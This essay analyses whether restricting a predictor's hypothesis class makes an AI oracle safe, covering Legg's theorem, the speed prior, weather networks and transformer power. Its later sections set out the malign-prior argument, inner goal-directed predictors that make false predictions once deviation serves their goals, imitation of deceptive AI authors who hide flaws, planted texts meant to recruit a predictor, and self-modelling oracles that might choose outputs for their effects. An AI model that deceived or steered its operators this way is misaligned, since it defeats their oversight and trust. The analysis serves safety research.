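A *finite-state machine* has a fixed number of internal states. It reads one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on the current state and the symbol. For example, a subway turnstile has two states, "locked" and "unlocked". Given enough states, such a machine can predict any repeating pattern, but it fails when prediction requires counting without limit. A short computer program can predict the sequence 01 0011 000111 and so on, in which each run is one longer than the last run of the same digit, but no finite-state machine can. A machine with k states that reads more than k zeros in a row must end the run in a state it was already in earlier in that run. It makes the same prediction both times, so it either misses the end of the run or predicts it too early.

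A *fixed-depth circuit* consists of layers of simple gates. The layers may get wider as the input gets longer, but their number stays the same. If the gates can take majority votes, such a circuit can determine whether most ballots in an election are marked yes, which no finite-state machine can do for elections of every size. Long chains of dependent steps are harder for these circuits. For example, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, they can't work out the final order of five cards after an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements. A finite-state machine can, using one state for each of the 120 possible orders. So if the conjecture is true, neither class contains the other.

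One suggestion in the thread was to use *total* languages, in which every program finishes. The suggested version also allows programs that run forever, such as a clock, as long as each next piece of output arrives in finite time. A total language can express a payroll calculation or a simulation of the solar system that advances second by second. It cannot express its own interpreter, a program that runs any program in the language from its text. With such an interpreter, one could write a program that takes the text of any program, runs that program on its own text, and returns a different answer. Given its own text, the new program would have to return an answer different from the one it returns, which is impossible.

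Restricting hypotheses to total programs rules out less than it may seem to. A total program can run any other program, even one that might never stop, for a trillion steps, or it can report after each step that the other program is still running, but it can't be guaranteed to produce that program's final answer. The restriction also removes one of the obstacles to building a Solomonoff-style learner, because every hypothesis eventually produces its next prediction.

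### What the Turing-completeness of physics shows

Physics is Turing-complete if its laws allow someone to build a system that can carry out any computation, given unlimited room and time. The *'computability' directory* on Gwern Branwen's website lists works on computing with billiard balls and on Turing-complete fluid flows, as well as works on flat origami and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, so the property is evidently common. A useful *Magic* player doesn't need to be able to work out every computation that the cards could encode.

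Turing completeness also requires unlimited memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 128 billion bits, so strictly speaking it is a finite-state machine with 2 to the power of 128 billion states. Any bounded region over a bounded time is similar, on the usual assumption that a forecast of given accuracy depends on a finite amount of information about the region. Forecasting a chaotic region takes more decimal places, but still a finite number. So no forecast about a particular place and date requires a Turing-complete hypothesis, and the critic's premise doesn't support the conclusion as it stands.

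That reply is incomplete, because a table with 2 to the power of 128 billion rows is also finite, and nobody could build or learn it. A rich hypothesis class helps in practice because it contains short descriptions, which a learner can find with less data. In the sequence of growing runs, a finite-state machine needs at least 1,000 states to predict every run up to length 1,000, and at least a million to predict every run up to length a million. The program "make each run one longer than the last" stays the same length however long the runs get. A learner that can consider this program may settle on it after a few runs, while a learner restricted to small machines keeps making wrong predictions. A better version of the critic's premise is that some parts of the world have short descriptions as programs but only impractically long ones in any weaker form.

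### Legg's theorem

Full generality has a price of its own. Solomonoff induction is fully general but no computer can run it, and in 2006 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, asked whether some simple algorithm that a computer *can* run comes close. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. He measures the complexity K of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

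K(p) ≥ n − c,

where c is a constant that depends on neither n nor p.

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of at least nearly n. The proof uses a program that runs the predictor, reads its guess for the next bit, and prints the opposite. If the predictor always guesses that the last bit will repeat, for example, the program prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The predictor is wrong every time, so if it can learn every sequence up to complexity n, this sequence must be more complex than n. But the program is only the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence can be at most slightly more complex than the predictor. The argument also covers predictors that give probabilities, because the program can print whichever bit the predictor gave the lower probability. It also works for measures of complexity that count running time.

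Legg shows that the bound is nearly exact by constructing a predictor that works for all sequences up to complexity n and whose own complexity exceeds n only by a term that grows like log n. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, and it must also be given the number of those programs that print forever.

The theorem rules out a small, elegant program that learns everything, but it is less of a problem for useful predictors. Legg points out that a predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. The sequences that defeat a particular predictor in the proof come from a program that runs a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts. The atmosphere doesn't do this to a weather forecasting program, although people who read the forecast might,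 which is a different problem. A large neural network is also already complex. With 180 million parameters at 16 bits each, it takes almost three billion bits to describe, so Legg's bound hardly restricts it.

Legg also finds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity. This result may matter more for safety, because it limits what anyone can prove about a powerful predictor in advance.

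### The speed prior

A designer can also keep every program in the class and change the weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* does this by counting a program's running time as well as its length. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* starts from the postulate that all data that would take longer than time t to compute should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to t.

The definition imagines running all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of length ℓ gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and it counts half as much. The prior is

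S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) Sᵢ(x), where the sum runs over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

and Sᵢ(x) adds up 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the programs p that print something beginning with x during phase i. A program of length ℓ that needs 2^k steps to print x first succeeds in phase ℓ + k. Adding its contributions from that phase onwards gives it a total weight of 2^(1−2ℓ−k).

Suppose two programs explain the data equally well. One is 10 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion, while the other is 15 bits long and takes 2^10 steps, about a thousand. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 32 times as much weight as the longer one. The speed prior gives the shorter program a weight of 2^(−59) and the faster one 2^(−39), which is about a million times as much. If the slow program is the true one, a learner using the speed prior needs about 20 bits of evidence in its favor before treating the two as equally likely.

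*The New AI* describes a computable method that predicts with this prior to any chosen accuracy, which is impossible with Solomonoff's. The method requires a stronger assumption, that a machine with limited resources generated the data deterministically. It is still extremely slow, so *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a version that limits program length and running time, without any guarantee that its results approach the full prior.

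The speed prior leaves the hypothesis class Turing-complete. A program that models the learner and its operators still gets some weight, though less if it runs slowly. So the speed prior makes general prediction more practical but does not answer the critic's objection.

### Weather forecasts from a bounded model

Weather forecasting is a good test of what a bounded class can do, because physics-based simulations are strong competition. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of 2022 land temperatures from WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind neural network, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a physics simulation many times with small variations. The comparison uses a standard error score that is lowest on average when the forecast probabilities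 match the true ones. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error was 25% lower. It was also better at predicting record heat. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every simulation in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

Part of this margin comes from faults in the physics ensemble that forecasters can correct. A routine statistical adjustment lowered the ensemble's error by 14%, after which it missed about as few records as the network did. DeepMind also checked the network's design against 2022 data during development, which may have slightly inflated the network's results.

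Other comparisons are less one-sided, especially for wind. In *Beyond the record* (2026), four AI systems all beat the physics ensemble on record heat and cold two days ahead, but one of them had a 29% higher error than the physics ensemble on record wind. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's own AI ensemble was substantially worse than its physics ensemble at forecasting wind speed ten metres above the ground. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI models reduce errors by 5% to 15% for most quantities several days ahead, but tend to make tropical cyclones too weak.

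*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes WeatherNext 2, whose core network has 24 layers. Each pass through the network advances the forecast by six hours, and its output becomes input for the next pass, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 passes. The depth of each pass is fixed, but the total depth grows with the length of the forecast, reaching 1,440 layers in the core alone for 15 days. The memory does not grow, because the program keeps only its last two weather maps between passes, each with about 87 million numbers stored at finite precision. The program is therefore an enormous finite-state machine with some random input. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of ECMWF's AI ensemble that has 16 core layers and runs in the same kind of loop.

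So a predictor with no Turing-complete hypotheses can forecast a large part of the physical world about as well as any known method, and often better than physics-based models. This refutes the critic's premise as a general rule. The atmosphere is a favorable case, though, because the same physical laws hold throughout it and the networks had decades of worldwide data to learn from.

### Transformers with and without written steps

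Language models show how easily a system can move from a weak class to a strong one. Nearly all of them are *transformers*, networks that pass a whole text through a fixed number of layers to produce the next word or piece of a word. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of an idealised transformer depends on how much it writes before answering. For a question of length n:

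| Written steps before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only ones within reach of fixed-depth circuits |
| about log n | at most slightly more |
| about n | everything a finite-state machine can solve, and some more |
| any polynomial in n, such as n² | exactly those a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer can compute more when it writes out intermediate steps, because it reads them back in. Each new word gives the computation another pass through the layers, and the text serves as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal show that t written steps are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

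*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a problem like the one with the five cards, restricted to 60 possible orders. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. Larger reasoning models working on two sets of mathematics problems lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy without their written steps. The theorems are about what happens as inputs grow, so a model with many layers can still solve short problems in a single pass.

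Researchers disagree about whether transformers are Turing-complete. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) argues that a fixed transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) argues that a transformer that does all its arithmetic at a fixed precision cannot be Turing-complete. Much depends on the surrounding software. *Position* (2026) cites work in which a fixed model with a fixed context window becomes Turing-complete once it can read and write an external memory.

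The software around the model matters more to the oracle debate than the model's label. Operators can turn a network whose single pass is a shallow circuit into something close to a general computer by letting it write more text and giving it somewhere to store that text. Anyone who relies on a weak hypothesis class for safety therefore has to control that software as well as the network.

### A world that contains computers

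The critic's case is strongest when the predictor has to predict a computer, or a person following written instructions. Suppose a network of fixed depth is trained on ten years of a company's payroll. It could learn to predict payslips from employees' hours and pay grades. But if the tax rules change and a programmer rewrites part of the payroll software, the network's predictions will be wrong until it has seen enough new payslips. A learner that can represent programs could read the new code and work out the payslips before anyone runs it.

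ECMWF ran into a mild version of this problem. Its AI ensemble starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather, produced by a physics-based program that people revise. When ECMWF tested the AI ensemble on the output of a new version of that program, the forecasts got worse, even though the atmosphere had not changed. ECMWF had to retrain the AI model on the new output, and it introduced the two upgrades together in May 2026.

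Much of what people want to forecast depends on computation, as the payroll does. Prices depend on trading software, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation. Statistics are still often useful for such forecasts. For example, an insurer can predict next year's claims without modelling any individual driver. Even a Turing-complete hypothesis class isn't always enough, because for many programs nobody knows a faster way to get the result than to run them. If a program takes a year to run on a large computer, a learner with exactly the right hypothesis about it may still have no answer by tomorrow.

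Bounded hypotheses are therefore good enough for physical systems with stable laws and plenty of data, and for averages over large groups of people. They are a poor fit for questions about what new software will do, what a team will find when it runs a new simulation, or whether a proposed AI design is safe. People in the thread wanted an oracle for a question similar to the last one, so the critic was right about the use that mattered most to them. Even this use doesn't require full Turing-completeness, because the oracle would only need to run any program for a large but limited number of steps, which a total language allows. But a class that rich also includes programs that plan, and models of the screen and the people reading it, so moving to a total language would not make the learner safe.

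## Agents inside the predictor's hypotheses

The remaining safety claim holds only if nothing in the learner selects its states or its display for their effects on the world. Solomonoff's formula doesn't select for those effects, but it adds up the predictions of every program that fits the data, and some of those programs contain agents. If one such program gets most of the weight, its output becomes the learner's answer, and an agent inside it may have chosen that output because of what people will do with it.

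The toy learner shows that the operators might get little warning. The two programs that remained after 0101 had made identical predictions up to then, so nobody could have told them apart by their track records. The one that then switches to 1s does so because the switch is written into it, so it is not an agent. The worry is about programs containing an agent that works out when a switch would be useful.

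### Christiano's argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the *universal prior* is "malign". The universal prior is the weighting of programs that Solomonoff induction starts from. Mark Xu restated the argument with examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

Suppose a learner has to predict what somebody will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning to the moment of typing. The third may be the shortest, because the beginning of the universe is probably much easier to describe than a furnished room. It needs by far the most computation, but the universal prior ignores running time. Xu adds a fourth program, which simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and pass on what the person types.

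The shortest way to do something is often roundabout, as the fourth program seems to be. Xu imagines a version of Python in which a programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost anything would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call the command that runs it. If the new language had safety features that ordinary Python lacked, nearly all its shortest programs would bypass them.

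Very simple rules can produce a rich world. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on, and people have built working computers in it. In a large enough world of this kind, left running long enough, something like evolution might produce beings that reason and want things. A program can turn such a world into a predictor just by specifying where to read the output, such as one particular cell at regular intervals.

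The beings might discover that their physics is simple. They could then infer that a short program describes their universe, and that its output therefore carries weight in the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. If such users base important decisions on those predictions, the beings could influence other universes by controlling the output. So they would work out which places in their world are simplest to read from, and write there exactly what the users' sensors are about to record. Each correct prediction keeps their program among the hypotheses that fit the users' data. When the users face a decision the beings care about, the beings would write something else. For instance, if the users ask which program to run next, the beings could supply one that serves their own ends.

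A program that predicts correctly and then deviates doesn't have to be longer than one that never deviates. It would be longer if the programmer had to write the deviation in, but here the deviation comes from the beings' own planning, so the program only has to describe the physics of their world.

### A few bits either way

Whether such a program would prevail depends on its length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the universal prior in a form that makes the comparison easy. Each hypothesis i gets a weight of 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Write σᵢ(x) for the probability that hypothesis i gave to the data x. After the data, the odds of hypothesis i against hypothesis j are

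2^(K(j) − K(i)) × σᵢ(x) / σⱼ(x).

If both hypotheses have predicted everything correctly, the second factor is 1 and only the lengths count.

Suppose the learner predicts images from a camera, and the program that generates them by simulating our universe takes 700 bits: 400 to describe the universe's laws and starting state, and 300 to pick out the camera. The beings in the other universe must also pick out our camera from all the data streams they could imitate. Their output can imitate only one stream, so they would choose at random, and each halving of the chance that they choose ours is equivalent to adding one bit to their program.

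They have one advantage, which Christiano calls the *anthropic update*. They can ignore all streams except those that feed important decisions made with a version of the prior that favours them. The prior has many versions because the length of a program depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses the standard reply that these versions agree more and more as data accumulate. But agreement in the long run doesn't remove the risk if one decision matters enough. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on those cases raises the chance of picking each one by a factor of a billion to a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

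Taking the higher figure, the beings need 660 bits to single out our camera. Their program must also describe their universe, specify where to read its output, and account for the chance that they never try this. If this overhead is 30 bits, the total is 690, which is 10 bits shorter than the honest program. The learner then gives the beings' program 1,024 times as much weight, or a probability of 99.9%. If the overhead is 50 bits, an increase of less than three characters of ordinary text, the beings' program gets 0.1%.

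Solomonoff induction's guarantee doesn't help much. It limits the learner's total surprise to the length of the true program, here 700 bits, and surprise at a bit that decides a war counts the same as surprise at any other bit. When the beings deviate, the learner has given the true outcome a probability of about one in 1,000, so its surprise is about 10 bits, and it then discards their program for good. The guarantee therefore allows about 70 such events.

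Nobody knows the real overhead. Xu tries to estimate it from the shortest known programs for the Game of Life, one of which takes 6 bytes. Adding 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading a cell gives 16 bytes, and Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. Even 80 bits is more than the 30 or 40 that the anthropic update saves by Xu's first estimate. But Xu also guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to describe the situation of somebody who is making an important decision with this particular prior. If the beings save most of that by aiming only at such situations, even 8,000 bits is a trivial overhead, which is the opposite of what the first estimate implies.

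One critic of Christiano's post broke the overhead into steps and guessed at each, for a total of 96 bits: 18 for the beings to appear, 18 for the output not to have started before they do, 40 for finding a place to write, 15 for deciding to imitate important streams, and 5 for deciding to deviate. The critic then pointed out that a program with no beings in it could restrict itself to important streams directly, and guessed that this would take 30 bits, 66 fewer. But the critic's ranges run from 47 to 277 bits for the beings and from 18 to 100 for the direct program, so either could take fewer bits. Christiano expects the direct program to be longer because it has to describe the prior itself, which he thinks takes far more bits than describing a simple universe with life in it.

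Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a different calculation by Wei Dai. Suppose that the other universe has the same laws as ours and that its inhabitants build a trillion working replicas of our planet. Locating each replica takes about as many bits as locating the original, so together the replicas have about a trillion times its weight. The learner should then expect one of the builders to intervene at any moment, causing the laws of physics to fail. Wyeth replies that such a hypothesis also has to specify the moment of intervention. Fewer than about a million moments have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so moments with short descriptions become rare as history goes on. A learner that keeps seeing no intervention should eventually stop expecting one, though Wyeth concedes that this could take many years.

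Wyeth used to think that reasoning with the universal prior was correct, and that if the prior gave such simulations significant weight, people should take them seriously too. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't include the assumption that it is running on a computer. Under the formula, its data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. That makes it a surprising coincidence that the data come from a predictor's sensors, and a hypothesis about beings who target predictors explains the coincidence. People don't need that explanation, because they already know that whatever makes predictions about the world is part of the world.

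### What the beings could know

A second criticism is that the beings cannot see which cell the program reads, because the instructions for printing are not part of their simulated universe. For every rule that prints a 1, there is also an equally short rule that prints a 0 instead. The critic who itemised the overhead concluded that the beings could only guess, and that writing in a special-looking place would be no better than writing anywhere else.

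Christiano answers that the beings don't have to know the rule. The honest program has to describe something like a magnetised spot on a hard drive on a moving planet, which is extremely awkward to do from the laws of physics. A civilisation that wanted outsiders to read its message could arrange clumps of matter the size of stars, control the most energetic events in its universe, or do several such things at once. It succeeds if more of the simple rules pick up its message than pick up one given camera. This seems a good answer, since the message only has to be easier to read than the honest alternative.

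The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist raised a more basic problem in 2024. The site had been debating the argument for years (its index page, *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025), usually in terms of beings who simulate other universes to find out who is using the universal prior. But no computer can calculate the universal prior. The beings live inside a program, so they cannot calculate it either, or simulate anybody who does. They can only study people who use some computable substitute. Any substitute that people would want to use has to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe before producing its first useful output is extremely slow, so it would get almost no weight. The beings therefore cannot work out how they want to use their influence over the universal prior, and they have almost no influence over the substitutes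 they can study.

The beings also face a timing problem. To see what a user of the substitute is about to decide, they would have to simulate that user running many programs, including the one that contains them. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time their simulation reached the moment when the user reads their output, they would have produced that output long ago.

Several people replied that the beings need only a rough idea of the prior. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what makes officials trust one adviser over another, and exploit it, without building a replica of the government. A chess program faces a similar regress, since it models an opponent who is modeling the program's replies, yet it can play quite well by treating distant moves as random. nostalgebraist answered that in some problems a small error changes the whole character of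 the solution. The beings' approximation contains simulated beings who use a cruder approximation, which may contain others who use an even cruder one, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small at every level.

Another reply gives the programs random numbers. Christiano and others have shown that machines that toss coins can consult a *reflective oracle*, which predicts machines that are themselves consulting it, without contradiction. A critic objected that if the beings look up what they are going to write and then write the opposite, the only consistent prediction is a fair coin toss, so their message is random. A defender of the argument replied that most situations are less perverse. If there are 2^100 possible messages and only two are consistent with the prediction, then narrowing the choice to those two conveys 99 bits. The critic said that nothing determines which of the two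 the oracle would give. They agreed that the question needs a mathematical model, which neither of them had. nostalgebraist's objection therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that the usual version leaves out how the beings find out what to write.

### Learners that a computer can run

Xu allows that the problem may not be relevant in the real world, because the universal prior is so hard to compute. A reviewer who posted a review under his essay disagrees and names three conditions that would be enough for the problem to arise: the learner prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it can reason well enough to estimate what kinds of civilisation simple universes tend to produce. The reviewer argues that every powerful learner needs the first, so speed priors and neural networks are at risk as well. The third condition is demanding,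 though, and weather networks come nowhere near meeting it.

David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) does not rely on Solomonoff induction. He imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle whose owners are in a dispute with neighbouring aliens. The owners ask how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and if they give in. By any normal calculation, approval is more likely if they fight. But the oracle reasons that briefly simulating an oracle at a decisive moment takes little compute. If there are 999,999 such simulations for every real case, the chance that its own case is real is one in a million. It also infers that the simulators probably have more in common with the aliens, and would show it an approving president only after a surrender. So it truthfully answers that approval is more likely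 if its owners give in.

Matolcsi thinks the owners asked for the wrong quantity. The decision matters enormously in the one real case and hardly at all in the simulations, so a person who weighed each case by its importance would ignore the simulations and fight. A pure predictor can't do this because it has no measure of importance. Its designers could try to exclude simulation hypotheses by hand, but they would have to define formally which hypotheses count as simulations, and that looks difficult. Matolcsi admits that the problem is unlikely to affect anyone soon, and Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

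The speed prior suggests why, since it subtracts one bit for every doubling of running time. A universe that has to run for 2^200 steps before anyone in it writes anything loses 200 bits. That is several times what the anthropic update saves by Xu's first estimate. An honest simulation of our own universe from the beginning would lose a similar amount. A learner with limited time would have to find shortcuts, as the weather networks do when they forecast without simulating the history of the universe.

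A shortcut could still contain an agent. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction that gives equal weight to all programs below a fixed length and running time. Its error guarantee is like the original's, but relative to the best program within those limits. Another commenter answered that a program simulating our universe would run too slowly to be among the hypotheses, so the search might instead find a compact general-purpose predictor, possibly one with goals. Such a program could predict well until a single false prediction would serve its goals, and then make that prediction. The commenter would "maybe pay $400" for a post showing that the guarantee rules this out. The guarantee alone can't rule it out because it still allows some serious errors, just as Solomonoff induction's guarantee allowed about 70.

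Penalising slow programs more heavily doesn't clearly remove this danger either. Xu reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast way to solve a problem may be to search for a smaller program and then run it. Searching for a faster inner program would take longer, so the combination of search and program with the shortest total running time may include an inner program that is slower than it has to be and could use the extra time to plan.

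The version of this problem that applies to machines people can build therefore does not require other universes. A search through a rich class of programs for one that predicts well may find one that does so because accurate prediction serves some further purpose. Its past accuracy will not distinguish it from a program with no such purpose. The likelihood of finding such a program depends on the search, and the arithmetic of the universal prior is little help in estimating it for any particular search.

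### Documents and their authors

A much more ordinary reason for a text model's hypotheses to contain agents is that people write texts for a purpose. Suppose a company is faking its accounts, and somebody gives a good predictor the first half of its prospectus. If the predictor detects the signs of fraud, its most accurate continuation is more fraud in the same confident tone. Somebody could use that continuation to cheat investors, even though the predictor has no goal of cheating them.

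Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare a language model to a device that predicts what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world become text on the internet and then training data. To predict the camera's output well, the model needs some representation of the world that produced it. The model treats a prompt as an observation that a certain text has appeared, infers what sort of world would have produced that text, and predicts what comes next in such a world. They think it implausible that a capable model would represent only a text's author, because what people write depends so much on their surroundings.

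A predictor is useful because an operator can give it the opening of a report on research that nobody has done and get a prediction of the rest. But the model also has to infer who wrote the report, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that it may be predicting another AI without the operator knowing. Suppose AI systems write 1% of the papers in some field, and an AI is 200 times as likely as a human to write a paper as good as the one described in the prompt. The odds that the author is an AI are then 200 to 99, a probability of about 67%. If AI systems write a fifth of the papers, the probability rises to 98%. So the model becomes more likely to imitate an AI as the operator asks for better work and as AI systems write more of the world's text, which they have been doing since 2023. If the model predicts that this AI would hide a flaw in its results, an accurate prediction of the report will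 include the hidden flaw.

The imitation can be a problem even if it isn't superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human who is doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence, or an AI of human ability that is doing the same.

Their main remedy is to choose prompts that make a trustworthy human author likely. An operator might date the paper to 2015, for instance, before any AI could have written it. The difficulty is that a prompt can only tell the model what appeared in its data. It can't tell the model what is true. A date or a web address at the top of a page is more text, and somebody could have forged it. If the content is far beyond what anyone knew in 2015, a good predictor may well conclude that the date is false. (Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI takes a different approach to authorship, recording each text as a claim that somebody made.)

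If a transformer that writes out its reasoning is a predictor, each step is a prediction of what some reasoner would write next. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that operators can trust the chain of reasoning only if they have grounds to trust whichever reasoner the model is predicting at each step.

All this assumes that the network is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other things that training on text might produce, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that tries to maximise its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They expect a plain predictor to be easier to get than other kinds of system because accurate prediction is a simple objective. They also consider careful prompting of predictors the safest known way to get work of human quality or slightly better from large language models. They are less sure that a model can still be understood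 as a predictor after developers have trained it further on human ratings of its answers.

For plain predictors, the argument from authorship is much stronger than the one about the universal prior, because the authors already exist. Most of them have never thought about the predictor, but an author who did could do more to influence its predictions. One LessWrong commenter imagines asking a superintelligent predictor to complete a certain text. The predictor considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over and filled the solar system with copies of one particular completion, designed to turn any predictor that reads it into an ally. With so many copies, that completion would dominate the forecast, and the predictor would print it. Another commenter found this far-fetched, and at the scale of the solar system it is, but a smaller version only requires someone who knows what a model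 will read and publishes enough of it.

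## Whether a predictor must model itself

A hostile author who plants texts for a predictor relies on it to model writers. The last objection in the thread under *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* is that the predictor would also model itself, foresee how its operators react to its debug view, and so knowingly change outside events.

That objection combines four claims. Suppose a hospital runs a predictor that forecasts the wait in its emergency department and shows the figure on a screen at the entrance. The claims would then be:

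1. The predictor's world model includes a server in the basement that forecasts waiting times. That server happens to be the predictor.
2. The world model identifies that server as the source of the figures the predictor is now computing.
3. The predictor forecasts what people will do when they see the figure, for instance that "six hours" will send some of them to a pharmacy.
4. The predictor picks the figure for what people will then do.

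The critic's premise supports the first claim well. The hospital's inventory lists the server, nurses complain about it in emails, and the predictor has learned from both. A general model of the hospital would leave out the server only if somebody censored the data. The other three claims need separate arguments.

### From a machine in the world to "me"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) that a system can represent the machine it runs on without identifying that machine as itself. He calls a system *self-unaware* if its world model gives no special label to the system, to any part of it or to anything it causes. His example is an oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico. The oracle may learn from news stories about an AI project on that supercomputer, but nothing in its world model marks the project as "me". Byrnes argues that no amount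 of third-person information adds up to a first-person perspective, and he compares this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

It seems logically possible for a predictor to have a complete model of the world without knowing where it is in that world. A street map can likewise be complete without a "you are here" sticker, and studying the map more closely won't tell you where you are. But every predictor of a data stream gets part of this information, because it has to identify where its data come from. In the example of the universal prior, the honest program used 300 bits to pick out the camera whose images it had to predict. Those bits locate the source of the data but not the machine processing them, which could be in another country.

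Training for accuracy may lead a predictor to model itself. Suppose the local newspaper prints the predictor's hospital forecast every evening, and the predictor reads the newspaper. One hypothesis could predict the printed figure by simulating the server that runs the predictor, using whatever the emails in its data reveal about that server. Another could copy the figure that the predictor computed that morning, if the learner has access to its own past outputs. The copying hypothesis is shorter and almost always right, so the learner would soon favour it. This hypothesis needs no concept of "I" to connect a number inside the machine to an event outside, and that connection is the part of self-knowledge that matters for safety. A commenter on Byrnes's post made the general point that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it.

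This pressure exists only if the predictor's outputs end up in its data. Another commenter suggested removing such loops, then doubted that anyone could. The commenter had worked for a company that sold advertising data. The company stripped personal details from its records well enough to meet the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity to about three people. Removing every trace of a widely read oracle from the internet would probably be harder than anonymizing those records.

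Byrnes replied that the danger requires the system to have information about both its own internal steps, such as writing a 0 in a certain register, and their effects, such as a programmer reading the 0 and changing plans. Cleaning the data targets information about the effects. Byrnes would instead block information about the internal steps, which he sees as a hardware and software design problem. In the hospital, that would mean giving the predictor the newspaper but never direct access to its own earlier figures. This would make its predictions of the newspaper slightly less accurate.

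### Foreseeing effects and choosing them

A predictor can foresee the effects of its own display without knowing that the display is its own. It can forecast what happens when the basement server shows "six hours" the same way it forecasts what happens when the radio reports a traffic jam. Identifying itself also doesn't give a predictor this foresight. A neural network that forecasts weather could contain an accurate label for the data centre it runs in but have no model of people, so it couldn't predict how they would react to its forecasts.

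In an example from Byrnes, an oracle predicts its own answer without recognizing that the answer is its own. The oracle is in Mexico, and newspapers have widely reported that it helped to cure cancer. Its operators now ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody cures Alzheimer's disease. The oracle may answer that scientists in Mexico will consult their oracle, which will recommend a certain treatment. If its world model wrongly depicts the Mexican oracle as manipulative, it will predict a treatment that a manipulative machine would recommend.

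Byrnes considers that error extremely unlikely because it would be so specific and have no apparent source. This seems too optimistic about a system that learned from the internet, where people have been writing stories about deceitful machines for decades. As a precaution, he recommends asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle.

The fourth claim doesn't follow from the third. The hospital's predictor can allow for the patients who will leave and still report whatever its formula gives, just as the seismologist knowingly lowered house prices without steering the property market.

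Selection can also happen without any of the other three. One commenter pointed out that evolution has no concept of itself and yet produces organisms that preserve themselves. The weather program that a television company retrained for audience size is a similar case. Byrnes accepted that blind selection can go wrong but thought it much easier to control than a system that plans with foresight. Keeping a program unaware of itself does not protect against blind selection, because the selection happens outside the program.

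The critic's premises therefore make it likely that a general predictor would represent itself and foresee some of its effects, but they give no reason to expect it to choose what it displays in order to cause those effects.

### Why the self-model cannot be exact

Even a predictor that identifies itself correctly cannot, in general, predict its own output by running a full copy of itself. The copy would begin by running another full copy, and none would ever finish.

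Unlimited computing speed would not remove every obstacle. Legg's proof about the complexity of predictors used a program that runs a predictor and prints the opposite of its guess. The same program limits what a learner can have among its own hypotheses. Take any computable predictor p, and write p(1 | x) for the probability it gives to a 1 after the data x. Now imagine a world that contains a copy of p and follows the rule

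next bit = 1 if p(1 | x) < 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

If p assigns a 70% probability to a 1, the world produces a 0. If p assigns it 20%, the world produces a 1. Because p never assigns the actual bit a probability above 1/2, its surprise is at least one bit at every step and at least T bits after T steps, which is no better than assigning 50% to each outcome every time.

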